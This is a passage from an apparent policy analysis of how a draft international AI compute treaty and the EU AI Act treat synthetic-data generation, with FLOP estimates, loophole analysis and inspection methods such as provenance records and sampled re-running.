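Meters on a facility's outside connections would miss text that never leaves the site. An operator could generate a corpus on some nodes and use it to train a model on another. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that limits between nodes do not prevent training inside a node. Training at the speed NVIDIA reports for DeepSeek-V3, 72 GB300s would pass the draft's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a day and reach the 10^24 ceiling in about 98 days.

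At 1 megabit per second, the traffic limit would still let only about 0.5 trillion tokens of text into that node in 98 days. The fast connection for loading models could deliver a full corpus much sooner, so inspectors would need to check what passes through it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that operators first put model weights on a server the inspectors trust, so that inspectors can examine the weights before they go to the node.

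The resulting model would also take up less than a thousandth of the space of its 15-trillion-token training corpus, since 11 billion parameters at two bytes each come to 22 gigabytes. Enforcing a cap on all generated text would therefore require counting tokens inside the facility, as the models generate them. Inspectors would have to check the operator's records, for instance by re-running samples of the declared work.

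## Counting generation as training compute and checking training data

An agreement that does not limit output volume can still restrict the use of a synthetic corpus. It can count the computation used to generate the corpus toward the training total of any model trained on it, or it can have inspectors check the data when a developer asks to train on it. Counting the computation would rule out huge corpora from large generators but would barely affect a developer who used a small generator. Checking the data fits the draft agreement better because the draft already requires developers to disclose their training data, but a disclosure requirement alone does not prohibit training on any of it.

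### What generation adds to the total

Generation takes about two FLOP per active parameter per token and training about six, so the costs for a corpus of D tokens are

generation = 2 × N_g × D

training = 6 × N_t × D

where N_g and N_t are the active parameters of the generator and of the model under training. The ratio of generation to training is N_g / (3 × N_t). If the two models are the same size, generation costs a third as much as training and makes up a quarter of the combined total.

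The next table gives the compute needed to generate each of the three target corpora, counting only the tokens written and assuming that the maker keeps them all.

| Generator | Active parameters (billions) | FLOP for 1 trillion tokens | FLOP for 15 trillion | FLOP for 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 | 3.4 × 10^21 | 5.1 × 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
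| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 7.4 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 |

If the draft agreement counted generation as training compute, generating 15 trillion tokens with DeepSeek-R1 would by itself exceed the agreement's 10^24 FLOP limit on training. Generating the same number with SmolLM2 would exceed only the 10^22 FLOP monitoring threshold.

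Reading and filtering raise the cost, since each prompt token takes as much arithmetic as a written one. If the generator reads a tokens for each one it writes, and the yield is y, the cost becomes

generation = 2 × N_g × D × (1 + a) / y

FinePhrase's generator read 2.9 tokens for each one it wrote. With that ratio and the middle yield of 0.7, generation takes 5.6 times the compute shown in the table. This greatly affects what a developer could train. The next table gives the largest model, in billions of active parameters, that could make one pass over a wholly synthetic corpus of 15 trillion tokens under a combined ceiling of 10^24 FLOP.

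| Generator | Generation not counted | Written tokens counted | Reading and discarded text also counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 11.1 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11.1 | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.1 | None | None |

If a developer used DeepSeek-R1 to generate the corpus, counting generation as training compute would lower the limit on training a model with 8 billion active parameters from about 21 trillion tokens to 8.2 trillion.

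Most makers of rephrased text would probably switch to a smaller generator instead. Experiments with generators of different sizes showed little or no gain above about 4 billion parameters, so the switch would reduce quality only slightly. Switching would work less well for checked solutions and agent transcripts, because a weaker generator solves fewer of the problems. At a yield of 0.2, generating a trillion usable tokens with DeepSeek-R1 would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a third of the ceiling. Counting generation and training compute together would therefore most restrict the data most likely to teach a model something its generator could not do reliably.

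For models of equal size, counting generation makes a modest difference compared with other changes in AI. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, better methods offset a one-third increase in the counted total in about three months. The draft addresses this trend separately by restricting research.

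### The European Union's rule

European law already counts some synthetic data generation as training compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and recital 111, an explanatory passage, includes synthetic data generation in that total. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to apply this. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

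The guidelines start from a broad rule that developers should count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. For synthetic data, the details are narrower:

- Generation counts only towards the 10^25 FLOP test for systemic risk. A lower line, at 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, and only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts towards it.
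- Generation counts only if the data is not publicly accessible.
- Discarded text counts. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 goes into the total.
- Failed experiments in data generation do not count if the developer discards the results.
- In distillation, the computation that originally trained the parent model does not count.

Under these rules, a developer who throws away 90% of a dataset counts the compute used to generate all of it, while one who abandons the whole dataset as a failed experiment counts none.

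The exclusion for the parent model's training has a large effect. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so if a treaty counted the parent model's training, any model trained on R1's text would exceed the draft's ceiling, however little of that text it used.

The exclusion for public data matters even more for a treaty. The European Commission explains that public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text, which is a sensible reason not to make every developer estimate the compute used to generate it. But NVIDIA and the Institute of Foundation Models have already published several trillion synthetic tokens, and a developer could train on them without adding any generation compute to its total. A new corpus would also drop out of the count once its maker published it. Negotiators who wanted the count to restrict large synthetic corpora could not copy this exclusion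 unchanged.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is ten times the draft's ceiling, so counting generation seldom changes whether a model exceeds it. Generating 15 trillion tokens with DeepSeek-R1 uses 11% of the threshold. Generation could still matter for a model just below the threshold. By the six-FLOP formula, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so generating a private synthetic dataset of about 4 trillion tokens with a model of R1's size would have pushed it over the threshold.

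Crossing the threshold in Europe also has milder consequences than under the draft agreement. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission has been able to impose fines for breaches since 2 August 2026. None of these rules bans the model, so the EU can tolerate rough estimates. The guidelines accept a figure that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, if the developer documents the method and assumptions.

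If the models are equally large and the yield is near 1, the true total would be a third higher than the figure reported by a developer who left out generation, just outside the 30% margin. Under a treaty that banned runs above a fixed total, that margin would cover the difference between a lawful run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a prohibited one of 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Measuring the computation

Developers can count operations from a model's design, as in the formulas above, or from the hardware it used. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak achieved. That share is easy to get wrong for generation, because decoding often achieves far less than the 50% that the European Commission assumes in two of its worked examples for training.

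Generating REWIRE's 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 H100-hours, which would be 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% of peak. Based on its 70 billion parameters, the generator would have needed only 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP to write those tokens, about one-eleventh as much.

Part of the gap comes from reading the source pages, and the rest is chip capacity that went unused. A treaty has to specify whether it counts the operations performed or estimates them from chip time and an assumed efficiency, because the choice can change the compute total for generation about tenfold.

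The two methods of estimating compute give different results even for training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. That difference is larger than the one-third that generation adds when the two models are the same size.

### The case for leaving generation out

Erben and colleagues wrote their study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and the views in it are their own. They recommend leaving reusable synthetic data out of the training compute count, but note that recital 111 supports including it.

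Under their test, a computation counts as training compute if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the current state of that model. AlphaGo Zero's games against itself count because each position was useful for training that particular version of the program. Generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it about 10^11, so leaving out the games would have missed nearly all the computation.

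A corpus from a permitted facility would usually fail both questions, because an existing model writes it, the text does not depend on the new model, and many developers can train on it for years. Erben and colleagues compare such text to human-written data, whose production nobody counts in FLOP. They also want to treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it.

They also object that it is hard to tell from a finished dataset whether a model wrote it, and harder to tell which model. The number of rejected samples varies from project to project. The UltraFeedback dataset used 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute use is secret.

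These arguments suit a regulator that wants to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, which is how Erben and colleagues think thresholds work best. They are weaker for a treaty that tries to stop developers from getting around a ban. Reuse is a reason to worry about a corpus, since one generation project could supply many training runs. It also creates an accounting problem. If ten models train on one corpus, a treaty could add all of the generation compute to each model's total, or only a tenth of it. The Commission's guidelines give no rule for dividing it. Adding the full amount to each total is safer, because a developer could otherwise reduce each model's share by planning more models.

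Erben and colleagues also suggest that developers need not track minor operations in detail if these together use less than 20% of training computation. Generation for a model of equal size is a quarter of the combined total, so it would not qualify for this exemption.

### Testing the industry objection

Industry raised a more direct objection during the EU's consultation. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the EU to drop the requirement. It argues that a synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in a final training corpus in its entirety, and that isolating the computation used to generate the parts that do is "technically infeasible".

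The claim about unused data is partly right, since REWIRE kept about a ninth of what it generated. But large projects can use most of their finished data. K2-Horizon's corpus contains about as many synthetic tokens as its developers' own pipelines produced, and Arcee trained on most of the mix it had prepared. The Commission counts both discarded and kept text because a developer uses the discarded text to find the text worth keeping.

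Counting generation compute is feasible for projects that keep ordinary records. A developer who knows the generator, the number of tokens used and the yield can calculate the compute from the formula above. If only half of a dataset goes into the final mixture, the developer can count half of its compute. Several research teams have published token counts and GPU-hours for their datasets, so the information exists, at least for teams that generate their own data.

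The records are sometimes imprecise, as the conflicting GPU-hour figures for the SYNTH dataset show. The objection is also stronger for purchased data and for text from a closed model, because the buyer may not know the yield or the generator's size. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) acknowledged both problems and proposed to accept reasonable, documented estimates. The final guidelines rely on the general 30% margin instead.

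That margin allows for a fair amount of uncertainty. Suppose a developer estimates that generation used a third as much compute as training, but the true yield was half what the developer assumed. Generation then used two-thirds as much compute as training, and the true total is 25% above the estimate. With a generator three times the size of the new model, the same mistake puts the true total 50% above the estimate, which is outside the margin.

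Under a treaty, the seller and the buyer might both operate in declared facilities. Inspectors could then get the missing figures from the seller, but a European developer that buys data abroad may be unable to get them.

### What the draft agreement covers

The draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters. Generating text does not change the parameters, so the FLOP it uses do not count towards any of the thresholds. A permitted facility could use 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 15 trillion tokens with DeepSeek-R1 without starting a training run, even though that is more FLOP than any lawful training run may use.

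The draft lists data generation among the methods of frontier AI development, so a coalition state could argue that a huge generation project is development work and not ordinary service. But the listing sets no limit on tokens or FLOP. For permitted training runs, inspectors would check that developers use only approved methods, and any novel method would be evidence of banned research. Rephrasing web pages is already common practice, so whether developers could use it would depend on what the coalition chose to approve.

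The duty to disclose all training data for runs above 10^22 FLOP is the stronger control. It lets inspectors see the corpus whether the developer generated it last week, bought it or stored it for years. The duty would cover almost any model trained on a full-sized corpus, but it would miss small, valuable datasets. A developer could further train a 37-billion-parameter model on up to about 45 billion tokens without exceeding 10^22 FLOP, and the SWE-Master dataset of software transcripts has only about a billion.

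Negotiators could extend the draft's definition to include generation. They would then have to reconsider the thresholds. Scher and colleagues chose these for training alone and expect states to adjust them. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP and needs no approval. Including the compute used to generate those tokens with gpt-oss-120B would bring the total to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and the training run would then need approval.

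### Checking the data and the work

Inspectors need evidence about where text came from and what a facility's chips did, whether or not generation counts as training compute. Four kinds of check can supply this evidence.

| Check | What it can show about bulk generation | What it leaves open | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data | What a declared training run will learn from | Text that nobody has yet trained on | Exposes the developer's data, including any customer conversations in it |
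| Provenance records | Which model wrote a dataset, how much it wrote and how much the maker kept | Whether the records are true | Exposes prompts and filtering methods |
| Workload declarations | How many tokens each model wrote, and for which large customers | What the customer will do with the text | Low for totals, higher for named customers |
| Sampled re-running | Whether the declared model wrote the declared text | Work missing from the records | High if inspectors read prompts and replies |

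**Disclosure** gives inspectors the documents themselves, which they could search for repeated openings, near-identical structures and several versions of the same source page. All of these suggest rephrasing, but they would not reliably identify the generator or show how much text the maker discarded. The EU requires only a public summary of training content, in the form set by the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to the unsigned industry submission, even that could expose highly sensitive data if developers had to update it for every minor version. An agreement could limit the exposure by letting inspectors examine the full corpus only on the developer's premises.

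**Provenance records** supply the missing information if the dataset's maker creates them during generation. A useful record would list the inputs needed for a FLOP count, including the generator, the source documents, the prompts, the dates, the facility, and the number of tokens read, written and kept. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, can tie the record to a particular dataset. Inspectors could compare the record with the facility's own declarations for the same dates, which makes a false record harder to sustain than an isolated claim.

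**Workload declarations** list which models ran in a given period, how many chips they used, and how many tokens they read and wrote. Erben and colleagues note that cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing and performance monitoring. Their proposals aim mainly to find large training runs, which stand out because they need thousands of closely linked chips for a long time. Bulk generation does not need those links, and at the hardware level it looks like other inference.

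Inspectors can still use a declaration to separate steady, repetitive jobs for one customer from ordinary chat traffic and decide which jobs to ask about. But they would need the customer's explanation, and perhaps some of the text, to distinguish a synthetic corpus from a large translation or summarizing job.

Erben and colleagues point out that cloud companies may resist sharing such data because of their duties to clients. The EU also has trouble obtaining it, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. A treaty that included the main host countries would have wider reach but would still need rules on who could see customers' identities.

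**Sampled re-running** tests whether the records are true. The operator first commits to a log of prompts, replies, model versions and settings, so that nobody can change it later. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen entries on a computer they trust. Small numerical differences between chips can change the output, so the comparison needs some tolerance. Instead of generating the reply again, inspectors can feed the recorded reply to the model in one pass and check whether each token was a likely choice, which is much faster.

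If a share f of the entries is false and inspectors check n of them, and each check always exposes a false entry, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

A 15-trillion-token corpus is about 1.7% of the yearly output of the 10,000-accelerator facility in the earlier calculations. If the operator had disguised that share of the log as something else, 175 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding a false entry, assuming entries of similar length. The checks would take very little computing. Privacy is a bigger problem, because a random sample of a public service includes private conversations. A sealed computer inside the facility could do the comparison and report only whether each entry passed, but inspectors would then learn nothing about the purpose of the text.

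Re-running also cannot find work that the operator never logged. To find it, inspectors have to compare the declared tokens with the facility's total capacity, using chip counts, electricity and measured throughput. Published training estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. If the inspectors' comparison were equally rough, it could miss about 29% of a facility's work, and a corpus needs only 1.7% of a year's output. Inspectors with direct access to the machines should do much better than analysts working from published figures, but they would have to account for more than 98% of the facility's capacity to rule out an unlogged corpus.
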